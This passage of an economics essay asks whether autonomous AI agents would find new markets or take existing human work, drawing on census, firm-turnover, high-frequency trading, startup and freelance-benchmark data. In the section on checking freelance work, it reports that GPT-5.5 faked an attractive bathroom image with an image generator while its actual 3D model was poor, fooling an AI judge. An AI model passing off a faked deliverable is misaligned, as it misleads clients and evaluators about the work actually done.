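| 2000–2018 | +4.7% | +9.1% | +3.0% |
| 1980–2000 | +1.6% | +3.9% | +0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8% | About 0 | −1.3% |

The researchers think that new work pays well because few people know how to do it, and that the advantage fades as others learn. In both kinds of new work, the older jobs pay less, which fits this explanation. The newest jobs might simply be better jobs that will go on paying more, but then it would be a coincidence that both kinds show the same pattern. The data can't separate the spread of skills from falling demand for them.

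If fading is the explanation, people who entered a new line of work kept some of their advantage for two or three decades. AI firms could copy a new skill to all their agents at once, so people might still find new work as often as before but have only a few months to profit from it.

Some people seem to move repeatedly into new kinds of work. Of the people in new work in 1940, 19 percent were in new work again in 1950, compared with about 7 percent of those who had been in older jobs. Many of the repeat entrants had moved to job titles that didn't exist in 1940. They are perhaps the closest human equivalent of a colonizer, although most people in new work in 1940 were in older kinds of job ten years later.

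### How much growth opens anything

New job titles show where people found work, but not how firms gained or lost markets. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016; published in *Econometrica* in 2019) estimated how much American growth came from creative destruction, new varieties, and firms improving products they already sold.

No dataset lists every product that American firms sell, so the researchers used employment records from 1983 to 2013 for private firms, excluding farming and several smaller sectors. In their model, a firm that takes over a rival's product gains many workers and the rival loses many, while a firm that improves its own product usually grows only a little. New varieties increase the number of products. The researchers inferred that number from total employment because the average size of firms hardly changed.

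About a third of new jobs came from firms that grew less than threefold in five years. That is more than a model can easily explain if creative destruction causes all the growth in it, because most firms would then grow or shrink in big jumps. Large firms also closed more often than such a model predicts. About 6 percent of larger firms closed each year, compared with 8 percent of smaller ones, but a firm with 16 equally important products should almost never close, because it would have to lose all of them first. The high closure rate makes more sense if many large firms depend on one very successful product.

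The next table gives the resulting estimates of where productivity growth came from.

| Share of growth from | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms improving their own products | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| New varieties | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Total productivity growth per year | 1.66% | 2.30% | 1.32% |

The patch model has no equivalent of a firm improving its own product. The occupant keeps its patch and makes it more productive, so nobody else gets an opening. If these estimates are right, most past growth opened few new niches for expansionists, and a forecast of rapid growth from AI doesn't by itself imply that many will open.

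The computer and communications industry may be a better guide to an AI boom than the whole economy. Its productivity growth rose from 12 percent a year in 1983–1993 to 26 percent in 1993–2003, then fell to 10 percent. During the fast decade, creative destruction's share of growth rose from 17 to 36 percent, while the share from new varieties fell from 6 to 3 percent. By these estimates, much of the acceleration came from firms taking markets from one another, although people remember the 1990s for new digital products. The model assumes that conditions are stable within each decade, which is a poor description of an industry in a boom.

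#### How uncertain the shares are

The estimates depend heavily on how one measures a firm's success. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues used changes in productivity instead of employment, creative destruction's share for 2003–2013 rose from 23 to 49 percent. When they measured job changes over one year instead of five, the share was 11 percent. Their model also produces too few firms with small job gains, which suggests that even the main estimate may overstate creative destruction's share.

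Official statistics could bias the estimate in the other direction. When a product disappears, statisticians often assume that its replacement's price, adjusted for quality, changed at the same rate as the prices of surviving products. They then miss some of the improvement that drove the old product out. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues estimate that official figures for 1983–2013 missed at least 0.6 percentage points of growth a year, mostly from creative destruction. Simply adding 0.6 points to creative destruction's contribution in 1983–1993 would raise its share from 28 to about 47 percent.

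How much new firms contribute to growth is also uncertain. Garcia-Macia and colleagues attribute between a fifth and a third of growth to firms less than five years old, depending on the decade. Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li later used the opening, closing and growth of individual plants to estimate how much each firm innovated. They credited firms up to five years old with almost half of growth, about three times their share of employment. New firms may therefore have found more opportunities than the earlier estimates suggest.

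### A rough disturbance rate

The growth estimates can give the patch model a more realistic disturbance rate than the invented ones used so far. For 1983–1993, Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimated a 21.5 percent chance that a new firm would take over a given product within five years, and a 9.4 percent chance that an established rival would. Together these come to about 31 percent over five years, or 7 percent a year. Weiss (2023), in *Market Concentration, Growth, and Acquisitions*, describes the same result as a 7 percent annual loss of a product's employment. At that rate, a firm keeps a product for about 14 years on average before another firm takes it over.

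By 2003–2013, the turnover rate had fallen to about 5 percent a year. New varieties were also arriving more slowly, and the number of products was growing by about 0.6 percent a year, down from 2.3 percent in the earlier decade. Colonizers in the patch model depend on the sum of turnover and growth. By these estimates, that sum fell from about 9.4 to 5.7 percent a year, so a colonizer would have needed a speed advantage about 65 percent greater than before to survive. The 65 percent figure applies for any competitor colonization rate, provided that rate was the same in both decades.

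The prairie comparison behind this calculation is loose in several ways. A gopher leaves bare ground that any nearby plant can use, but a firm that makes a product obsolete is already selling the replacement. The 7 percent therefore measures successful takeovers of a market, which leave it empty for hardly any time. An AI agent couldn't earn a living from this turnover just by entering markets quickly, because it would usually have to make the better product itself.

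Products also shrink before anyone replaces them. Weiss cites an estimate that growth elsewhere in the economy reduced a product's employment by another 5 percent a year. If soy milk improves, sales of oat and almond milk fall, even though both remain on the market. Patches in the basic model are all the same size and can't shrink this way.

The rate also depends on what counts as a patch. Weiss cites a study of retail data from 2006–2015 in which a typical product's sales peaked after a year and then fell 30 percent annually. An agent that depended on selling individual grocery products would face much faster turnover than one that depended on a whole line of business.

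In nearly all these takeovers, people ran both the winning firm and the one it displaced. Many workers could move to the winner or to a different industry, so an annual product turnover of 7 percent didn't shrink the human niche by 7 percent a year. If AI-run firms with few employees won the same contests, people would bear much more of the loss.

### Signs of slowing before generative AI

Firms less than five years old held 23.5 percent of American private-sector jobs in 1983–1993 but only about 15.5 percent in 2003–2013, according to Garcia-Macia and colleagues. Between those periods, five-year job creation fell from 44 to 32.5 percent of total employment, while job destruction fell only from 32 to 30 percent. The slowdown, which economists call a decline in *business dynamism*, was therefore mainly in job creation, and new firms accounted for about two thirds of it.

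The decline could be due to how large firms behave, as Weiss proposes, rather than to the economy running out of possible products. When a firm invents something that improves its whole industry, it takes sales from every older product, including its own. If it takes over a rival's product instead, that rival loses the most. A firm that sells a large share of an industry's products therefore has more reason to go after its rivals' products than to improve the industry generally. Smaller firms expect to lose what they invent, so they invent less.

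When Weiss fitted a model of this kind to American data, a fall in large firms' costs explained 35 percent of the slowdown in long-run growth. An expansionist agent could have the same effect. Its threat to the products of everyone around it would discourage the research that creates new openings, and the agent's success might start to close the frontier. Such an agent could reduce the disturbance it depends on, whereas a weed has no influence over the gophers.

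Slower turnover has some benefits for people in settled niches, since firms that rarely lose markets can offer more secure jobs. It is worse for newcomers of any kind, including young people and small businesses. An AI agent entering such an economy would find fewer open niches but many established firms no longer used to competition.

#### Falling research productivity

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues looked at the supply of ideas more directly. In 2020, they reported that the growth produced by each unit of research effort in the United States had been halving about every 13 years, so research effort had to double about that often to keep growth constant. In their best-known example, the computer chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

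This is the main evidence for the growth models' assumption that each further percentage gain in ideas takes more work. The number of researchers rose enormously over the period it covers, so it also shows that an economy can keep growing for decades despite this, as long as it can find more researchers.

In 2025, Teresa Fort and colleagues questioned whether a shortage of ideas was the problem. They reported that American firms were getting more patents per researcher than before, and that the link between patents and growth had been fairly stable. They also found a long decline in growth unrelated to patenting. If they are right, ideas were available and something else was holding growth back, perhaps the kind of competition that Weiss describes. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms can use them to block rivals as well as to protect new products.

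Growth missing from official statistics explains less of the decline in research productivity. Adding 0.6 percentage points to the 1.32 percent annual growth of 2003–2013 would raise it by almost half and make researchers look more productive in that period. But missing growth would have to keep increasing to offset a decline that halves productivity every 13 years.

### Fast traders and brief openings

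Financial markets provide a rare example of automated agents that make money from short-lived openings. A futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so their prices should move together. When the futures price jumps, the fund's price takes a moment to catch up. The first trading program to detect the jump can buy the fund at the old price for an almost certain profit.

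Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied these gaps in a 2015 paper. According to the Richmond Fed's summary of their results, the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one stayed about the same. Traders had spent heavily on faster equipment between those years. The size of the profit depends on how far prices move, so faster trading changed who collected it but did not reduce it.

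Openings keep appearing at the same rate, but competitors reach each one sooner. A trader who was fast enough in 2005 would have been far too slow six years later. A frontier can therefore remain a source of income indefinitely while almost everyone is shut out of it.

#### Who wins the races

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) provides a broader measurement, using nine weeks of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Ordinary market data list only the orders that succeeded, but these messages also included failed attempts. So when several traders tried to use the same outdated price at almost the same moment, the researchers could identify both the winner and the losers.

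Traders ran an average of 537 such races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest British companies, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 percent of trading in these shares. The researchers estimate that similar races in stock markets around the world were worth about $5 billion a year.

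Six firms won 82 percent of the races. A small advantage in speed was enough to win most of them, and a few firms consistently had it. On the prairie, by contrast, new ground supports a scattered population of weeds. If AI agents compete for new markets the way these firms did, a frontier with thousands of openings a day might support only a handful of agents.

The fast firms made this money from other traders. Somebody has to offer a price before a faster firm can exploit it, and firms outside the top six provided 58 percent of the offers that traders took in races. To cover these losses, traders who offer prices leave a wider gap between the price at which they will buy and the price at which they will sell. On £1 million of ordinary trading, that gap cost investors a little over £300, of which about £53 was due to races. New openings appeared every minute, but other traders already occupied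 them, and the fast firms' income came partly from slightly higher trading costs for everyone else.

The same top six firms also did part of a market maker's traditional work, providing the other 42 percent of the offers in races. Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks did most of that work. Computers then replaced most of them, which made trading cheaper for investors. So automated traders were good at both reaching brief openings and holding the main business, which is evidence against the trade-off that the frontier hope depends on. Trading suits them unusually well, though, because the product is already digital and a computer can do the whole job.

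Exchange rules create these particular openings. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so one trader always comes first even when many react to the same news at once. An exchange could instead collect orders over a short interval and process them together, which would make a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut this kind of trading cost for investors by 17 percent. A government that wanted to keep expansionist agents on a frontier would have to decide whether to preserve openings like these, since closing them would help ordinary investors but leave the fastest agents looking for something else to do.

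### When a new firm has hardly any employees

Most of these records track new work through the people who do it. The census adds a job title only when enough people write it down. A new industry in which AI agents did all the work would therefore add nothing to the index, however large it became. Autor and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 study that automation has plausibly created new tasks for machines, but that they can't measure them.

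A future fall in the number of new job titles would be hard to interpret because the census records only the new work that people do. Suppose an economy produces 100 new tasks a year and people take 60 of them. If the frontier closes and only 10 new tasks appear, people might take 6. If the economy instead produces 1,000 new tasks and machines take all but 6, the census will show the same fall. Expansionist agents would have 4 openings in the first case and 994 in the second.

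Estimates based on job flows would have a similar problem. If an AI-run firm with 10 employees took a market from a firm with 1,000, employment records would show a large loss and a tiny gain. A researcher who judged the success of a firm's products by the size of its workforce would conclude that the newcomer had achieved very little. Garcia-Macia and colleagues repeated part of their analysis using manufacturers' output instead of their employment, and creative destruction's share of growth hardly changed. That supports using employment data for 2002–2012, when output and employment still moved together.

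The old records are more informative about the things AI doesn't change. A new product will still need buyers, so the finding that new work follows demand probably applies to AI-run firms too. The records also set a benchmark for speed, since Americans took about five decades to move 18 percent of the workforce into new kinds of job. If AI displaced people much faster than that, they would have to find new work faster than they have in the past to make up for it.

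The London data identified every participant and included failed attempts, so the researchers could see who competed for each opening as well as who got it. This suggests that a better record of the wider economy would include which firms and agents tried to enter a market, whether anyone already held it, and how much of the work people did afterwards. AI agents would need some form of registered identity before anyone could compile such a record.

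## What AI has taken up so far: new markets, existing work and shared inputs

Generative AI became widely available in late 2022, so economists have about four years of data on how people use it. More people have started businesses in the industries where it is useful, although many of those businesses may compete in existing markets. AI has also become much better at work that people already sell, and the companies that build it compete with households for electricity and memory chips. People directed nearly all the firms involved, so these trends show what has been profitable under human direction and are weak evidence about what an autonomous expansionist agent would choose.

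### More startups where AI is useful

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) compares American industries that differ in how much of their work AI can help with. It measures this exposure from records of what people asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to do in December 2024. An industry is highly exposed if it employs many people in occupations whose tasks often came up in those conversations. Software ranks near the top, health care in the middle, and mining and delivery near the bottom.

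After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms rose about 20 percent more in the half of industries more exposed to AI than in the less exposed half. This figure measures the gap between the two halves, not growth across the whole economy. The gap would be the same if the number of new firms fell 10 percent in the less exposed half and rose 8 percent in the more exposed half.

The gap is only 3.8 percent in another source, applications for a business tax number. Those data cover about 20 broad sectors, each of which mixes exposed and unexposed industries, and this may hide part of the difference. The two sources also don't measure quite the same thing, because some people apply and never open a business. Both show more entry in exposed industries, but the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

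Entry grew most in places where founders used to be at a disadvantage: outside California, Massachusetts and New York, where most venture capital is, and in counties with few workers who specialised in the industry. Cheap AI help may let founders reach markets that once required a local network of experts and investors. In the patch model, this would raise the colonization rate of people as well as machines.

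Bena and colleagues also checked whether founders had started firms because they were losing their jobs. Founders in exposed industries became more likely to come from fast-growing employers and no more likely to come from shrinking ones, so most of them probably started firms because they saw an opportunity.

#### Smaller firms, more jobs

Startups in highly exposed categories now begin with about a quarter fewer employees than one would expect from the trend in other categories. Even so, there are enough of them that employment in firms less than two years old rose 7.4 percent more in exposed industries, and average pay in those firms rose about 5 percent more. Employment in older firms didn't change significantly.

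This is encouraging for people, but very young firms employ few of them. If such firms have 3 percent of an industry's jobs, a 7.4 percent increase adds only about 0.2 percent to the industry's total. Older firms would outweigh that gain by cutting a small percentage of their jobs.

### What the new firms sell

Among startups founded since 2023 whose websites had enough information to classify them, 42.8 percent sold a product that depends on generative AI. Bena and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is creating new markets as well as making existing ones cheaper to enter.

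However, a new product doesn't always open a new market. Most of these AI companies (57 percent) make tools for a particular industry or type of work. Suppose one of them sells software that drafts contracts. If a law firm buys it and employs fewer paralegals, the software has taken over existing work. But it has opened a new market if the buyer is a shopkeeper who could never afford a lawyer. The same product can do both, and researchers would need to know what each customer did before buying it to tell how much of each is happening.

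The sample also comes from Crunchbase, a database that investors use to find deals with innovative companies. A new hair salon is unlikely to appear in it, so the 42.8 percent figure is weak evidence about new businesses in general.

Most of these companies also depend on someone else's AI. Only 1.3 percent build core models or similar infrastructure. About 44 percent depend heavily on outside models for their main product, and another 51 percent combine outside models with substantial technology or data of their own. A handful of model developers could therefore raise prices, withdraw access or launch a competing product, so a startup may keep its market only as long as its supplier prefers selling to it over replacing it.

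This matters for the hope that the frontier stays open because it lets the suppliers expand without finding openings themselves. They can wait for thousands of small firms to discover which markets are worth having, then enter the best ones. They would have some idea where to look, since they can see how much computing each customer buys.

### AI or remote work?

*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) covers the same Census applications over a longer period, up to March 2026, and uses an exposure index that runs from about −2 for farming to 2 for finance. Across 19 sectors, each extra point on the index was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth in applications since October 2022. Applications rose 46 percent in professional services and 7 percent in construction, and fell 17 percent in farming. Finance, the most exposed sector, is an exception, as its applications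 rose only 7 percent.

The difference appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, then returned in spring 2024 and kept growing. Gallacher suggests the second rise may reflect wider adoption and the arrival of AI agents that can carry out several steps of a task on their own.

The trouble is that industries where AI is useful are also industries where people can work from home. Gallacher tested this with 82 narrower industries. When the analysis included both AI exposure and remote work, industries suited to remote work still had much faster growth in applications, while the effect of AI exposure disappeared. (The estimate even turned slightly negative, though not by a statistically significant amount.)

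Gallacher replies that remote work and AI exposure both come from doing a job on a computer, so controlling for one removes much of the other. That is a fair point, and the timing also somewhat favours AI as the explanation, because remote work had already spread by 2021 and the gap grew most after spring 2024. Still, if remote work made it easier to start a consulting business, it could explain much of the same pattern. Bena and colleagues checked that their result wasn't a rebound in industries that lost many firms during the pandemic, but this doesn't rule out remote work, since industries with few closures can also suit working from home.

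### Record applications, few employers

Americans filed 5.7 million applications to start businesses in 2025, the most in the two decades of records (Ember, 2026, *America's Enterprising Spirit Is Booming After Decades-Long Slump*). Few of these applications will ever lead to a business with employees. The table uses monthly releases of the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) and, for October, figures from *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026).

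| Month of application | Applications | Expected to have employees within a year | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 535,041 | 31,434 | 5.9% |
| July 2026 | 578,926 | 29,959 | 5.2% |
| September 2026 | 534,947 | 29,022 | 5.4% |
| October 2026 | 501,609 | 27,867 | 5.6% |

Applications jumped in the summer of 2026 and then fell back, but the expected number of employers barely responded and drifted down slightly over the year. About one applicant in eighteen is likely to hire somebody within a year. The table shows each figure as first published, and the Census Bureau revised its seasonal adjustments and its data on actual business formation in November 2026, so the months aren't perfectly comparable, though the broad picture doesn't depend on those revisions.

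The projection leaves out owners who work alone for years, and some of them may be running businesses that AI makes possible. According to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom*, business applications from one-person firms have risen more than 20 percent since early 2025, while those from likely employers have stayed about flat. Nearly half the growth in solo applications came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology and finance.

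But some of these people were already in business. Changes in tax policy pushed sellers on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register formally, which adds firms to the statistics without adding anything to the economy. Wink (2026), in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, describes a home health aide who keeps her job but files for a tax number so that she can do the same work for private clients at weekends. Solo filings have more than doubled since 2019, yet full-time business owners still make up about 6.1 percent of working Americans.

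If a doubling of solo filings had opened many new niches, more people would probably be earning a living from them by now. They may do so in a few years, or the new niches may be too small to support anyone full-time. Many applicants may also be dividing up existing markets, which in the patch model would mean more colonizers arriving at the same number of patches. None of these records can rule that out.

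### Work that people already sell

The hope that new niches will keep opening assumes that people have an advantage in existing work. The most direct test of this so far is the *Remote Labor Index*, a set of 240 freelance projects that people had already done for money or could put a price on. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected most of them by buying samples of past work from freelancers they hired on Upwork. The projects include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, although a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

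An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work without help. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the professional delivered. The agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work and that work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

The table combines the results from Mazeika and colleagues with later ones from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

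| Date | AI model or agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Part of the early increase came from a better setup for the agents. By mid-2026, the testers gave each agent a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI to criticise its drafts. Firms would use these systems in the same way, so the later scores are more relevant to the economy, but the models alone didn't improve sixteenfold.

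Every project in the index is existing work that somebody earned or could earn money by doing. AI became useful for this work without needing a new market. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, describes the question for the economy as whether AI's abilities grow faster than the areas where people have a comparative advantage. On this evidence, AI is catching up quickly in work that people already do.

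Taking on longer projects doesn't protect people from AI competition either. In coding, AI usually does worse on tasks that take a person longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for this pattern in the index and found instead that success stayed level or rose slightly with project length. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The tasks left for people are therefore scattered, and a freelancer can't easily predict which ones will be safe next year.

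#### When it pays to replace a freelancer

The share of work that AI can profitably take may be smaller than its success rate, because failed attempts also cost money. The testers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 at a 15.8 percent success rate, which is more than the average professional charged. At a 41.3 percent success rate, the cost would fall to about $360, which is below the average professional's price but above the price of a typical small project.

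A client who knew in advance which projects AI does well could pay much less, because fewer projects would fail. But somebody has to check the work. The testers tried to automate this step with an AI judge, which had matched human judgments of earlier AI models on average. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was poor. The judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this.

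Checking could therefore remain human work for a while, as Catalini and colleagues expect. But checking projects would take far fewer people than doing them did, unless there were many more projects.

#### Producing the work and keeping the client

To hold a niche, a freelancer has to do good work, but also find clients, work out what they want, respond to complaints and take responsibility for mistakes. The index leaves out these other tasks. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed conversation with the client, physical work, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The final set of projects covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

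A real job may also be a harder test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

People's other advantages in existing work also seem to be weakening, at least on Upwork. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers and about 2.3 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7 percent in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful.

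A good reputation helps an established freelancer keep clients when a cheaper competitor comes along. If clients now care less about reputation, newcomers of any kind can take that freelancer's work more easily. The change is modest, though, since reputation still predicted hiring after ChatGPT's release, just less well than before. The newcomers in this study were also other people rather than AI.

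The results from the index are evidence against the idea that the existence of a frontier is enough to protect people. They weaken the assumption that an AI agent would find established work too difficult to take over. They don't show an agent choosing established work over new work, because researchers gave the agents these projects and human clients on Upwork decided whom to hire.

### Old tasks or new ones?

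Most records of how people use AI can't show whether they are doing anything new with it, because researchers classify the uses by existing jobs. For example, OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) compared the tasks in more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users with each user's occupation. It found that 16.8 percent of work messages were about a task from another occupation, as when a salesperson analyses data or a marketer fixes a website.

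OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, the full report, also has a category for generic tasks such as writing and scheduling, which appear in many jobs. The published percentages imply that about 61 percent of work messages were generic, 22 percent belonged to the user's own occupation and 17 percent to someone else's. The scheme has no category for tasks that no occupation yet includes, so the researchers would have had to count any new kind of work as an existing one.

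The study can't measure new tasks, but it shows AI helping people do work from each other's niches. When a shop owner reviews a contract with ChatGPT instead of paying a lawyer, a different person is doing an existing task. Often, though, the shop owner would not have paid anyone to review it, so the work is additional.

Freelance projects offer some evidence of new work for people. A later study in the same series, also titled *Work at the Frontier* and produced by OpenAI with Upwork, found that clients combined skills in new ways when they asked for help with AI. These projects were larger than others of a similar type. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed budgets were about 52 percent higher and that people hired by the hour worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. Posted hourly rates were only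 1.5 percent higher.

AI-related projects therefore seem to create more paid hours without paying much more per hour. This differs a little from the pattern in the American census records, where jobs with new titles paid a premium for years. Perhaps many freelancers learned the new skills quickly, or clients chose AI for their biggest projects. The study compares projects at a single point in time, so it can't show what caused the difference.

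#### Inside an AI company

Anthropic may give an early view of the new work that arises around AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. The agents also produced more than anyone could read. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

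Employees responded by building tools to track the agents and by monitoring what they did, which the researchers call "meta-work". Hardly anyone did this a few years ago, so it is a good candidate for a new task. But existing employees took on this work, and junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of the company's hiring over the same period.

An AI company is not typical, and this one was growing fast, so it could create new work without laying off the people who did the old work. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reviewed recent studies of AI's effect on jobs more widely and called the evidence inconclusive. One study found that employment fell for young workers in occupations exposed to AI, another found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than in others, and a third found that job advertisements had begun to decline before ChatGPT came out. Brookings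 also notes that these studies track existing occupations, so they would miss any new ones AI is creating.

### Electricity, memory chips, water and land

Even an AI service that opens a new market needs electricity, chips, water and land, which people also use.

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would double their electricity use, from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 1,000 in 2030, or roughly 16 percent growth a year. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency expects grid connection delays and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment to limit growth. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centres than the local grids can support, so some of those projects will never be built.

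#### Who pays for the grid

More demand for electricity can lower household bills or raise them. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents each. Data centres then buy another 5 billion. If serving them adds $200 million to the cost, everyone's price falls to 8 cents, because more customers share the existing lines and power stations. If it adds $800 million, the price rises to 12 cents.

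Both cases have occurred in the United States. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group reported in 2025 that inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall in states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024. Existing capacity could serve much of that growth. But in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, spare capacity ran short, and the annual cost of keeping enough power stations available rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of this to existing and expected data centres. Households and other businesses paid part of it, even though they hadn't used more electricity.

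A regulator can change who pays, for example by making data centres cover the cost of new power lines. The prairie has no equivalent when a weed takes water from the grass.

#### Memory for phones and memory for AI

The same few factories make memory for phones, laptops and AI servers. Making one gigabyte of the fast memory that AI chips need takes up factory space that could make about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. In December 2025, Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply bigger and faster-growing customers. Prices of ordinary memory rose steeply that winter, which made phones and computers more expensive to build.

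The shortage hurt people who wanted a new laptop, even though no AI took their jobs and no company meant to harm them. It should be temporary, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to build factories, which take a few years to open. The relief could be brief if AI companies' demand grows as fast as the new supply.

#### Shortages that investment can't fix

The table separates what companies can build from what they can't.

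| Input | What investment can add | What stays limited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory and other chips | Factories, within a few years | Little, for a long time |
| Grid connections | Lines and transformers, often after years of delay | Routes that residents will accept |
| Electricity | Power stations and solar panels | Sites for them and, much later, the planet's capacity to lose heat |
| Water | Recycling, or cooling that uses less water and more power | The supply in a dry river basin |
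| Land | Taller buildings and more remote sites | The amount in any one place |

Data centres use a small amount of cooling water nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres had directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, or roughly half a litre a day for each person in the country. Power stations consumed about twelve times as much to supply them with electricity. Where the water comes from matters more than these totals, because a data centre in a river basin that is already short of water competes directly with farms and homes.

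Land is similar. Solar panels on good desert sites would have to cover about 1,500 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Greater London, to supply all the growth in data centres' electricity use up to 2030. The world has plenty of desert, but companies like to build near cities, fibre-optic cables and existing power lines, where people also want to live. Land in these places already behaves like the fixed factor in Barnett's model and goes to the highest bidder.

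So far, most of the scarcity comes from how fast demand has grown, and investment can relieve it. The shortage still hurts people in the meantime, and a family that moves away because of high rents may not return when it ends. The evidence is also limited to companies that answer to shareholders, regulators and customers. An agent that always wanted more would have the same reasons to bid for these inputs but might not stop when the returns became ordinary.

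### Computing in orbit

If scarcity on Earth pushes computing outwards, data centres in space should be an early sign, and companies have started to try them. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip. That month Google also announced Project Suncatcher and said it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres, and a few days later it took over the AI company xAI.

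These projects show that serious companies are interested in the idea, but a one-chip satellite only tests whether the equipment survives, and asking permission for a million satellites is very different from building them.

The main obstacle is the cost of launching. A solar array like the one in the earlier launch-energy example weighs about 18 kilograms for each kilowatt it produces. At $1,500 a kilogram, about the list price on a fully loaded Falcon Heavy rocket, launching each kilowatt of capacity costs roughly $28,000. The same money would buy a kilowatt of continuous power on the ground for more than 30 years at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. At $200 a kilogram, the launch would cost about $3,700, or a little over four years of power. Google's researchers also gave $200 as roughly the price at which orbit could compete with the ground, and thought launch prices might fall that far by the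 mid-2030s.

This calculation makes orbit look cheaper than it is because it leaves out the chips, the solar panels and the large radiators needed to get rid of heat. The equipment would also be hard to repair, and AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. But a company facing a five-year wait for a grid connection on the ground might pay a lot more for power in orbit to avoid the delay.

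Data centres in space could therefore relieve some pressure on Earth if launches became much cheaper before the best sites on the ground ran out. But while SpaceX was planning its satellites, xAI was running one of the world's largest AI data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, partly powered by gas turbines that local residents had opposed.
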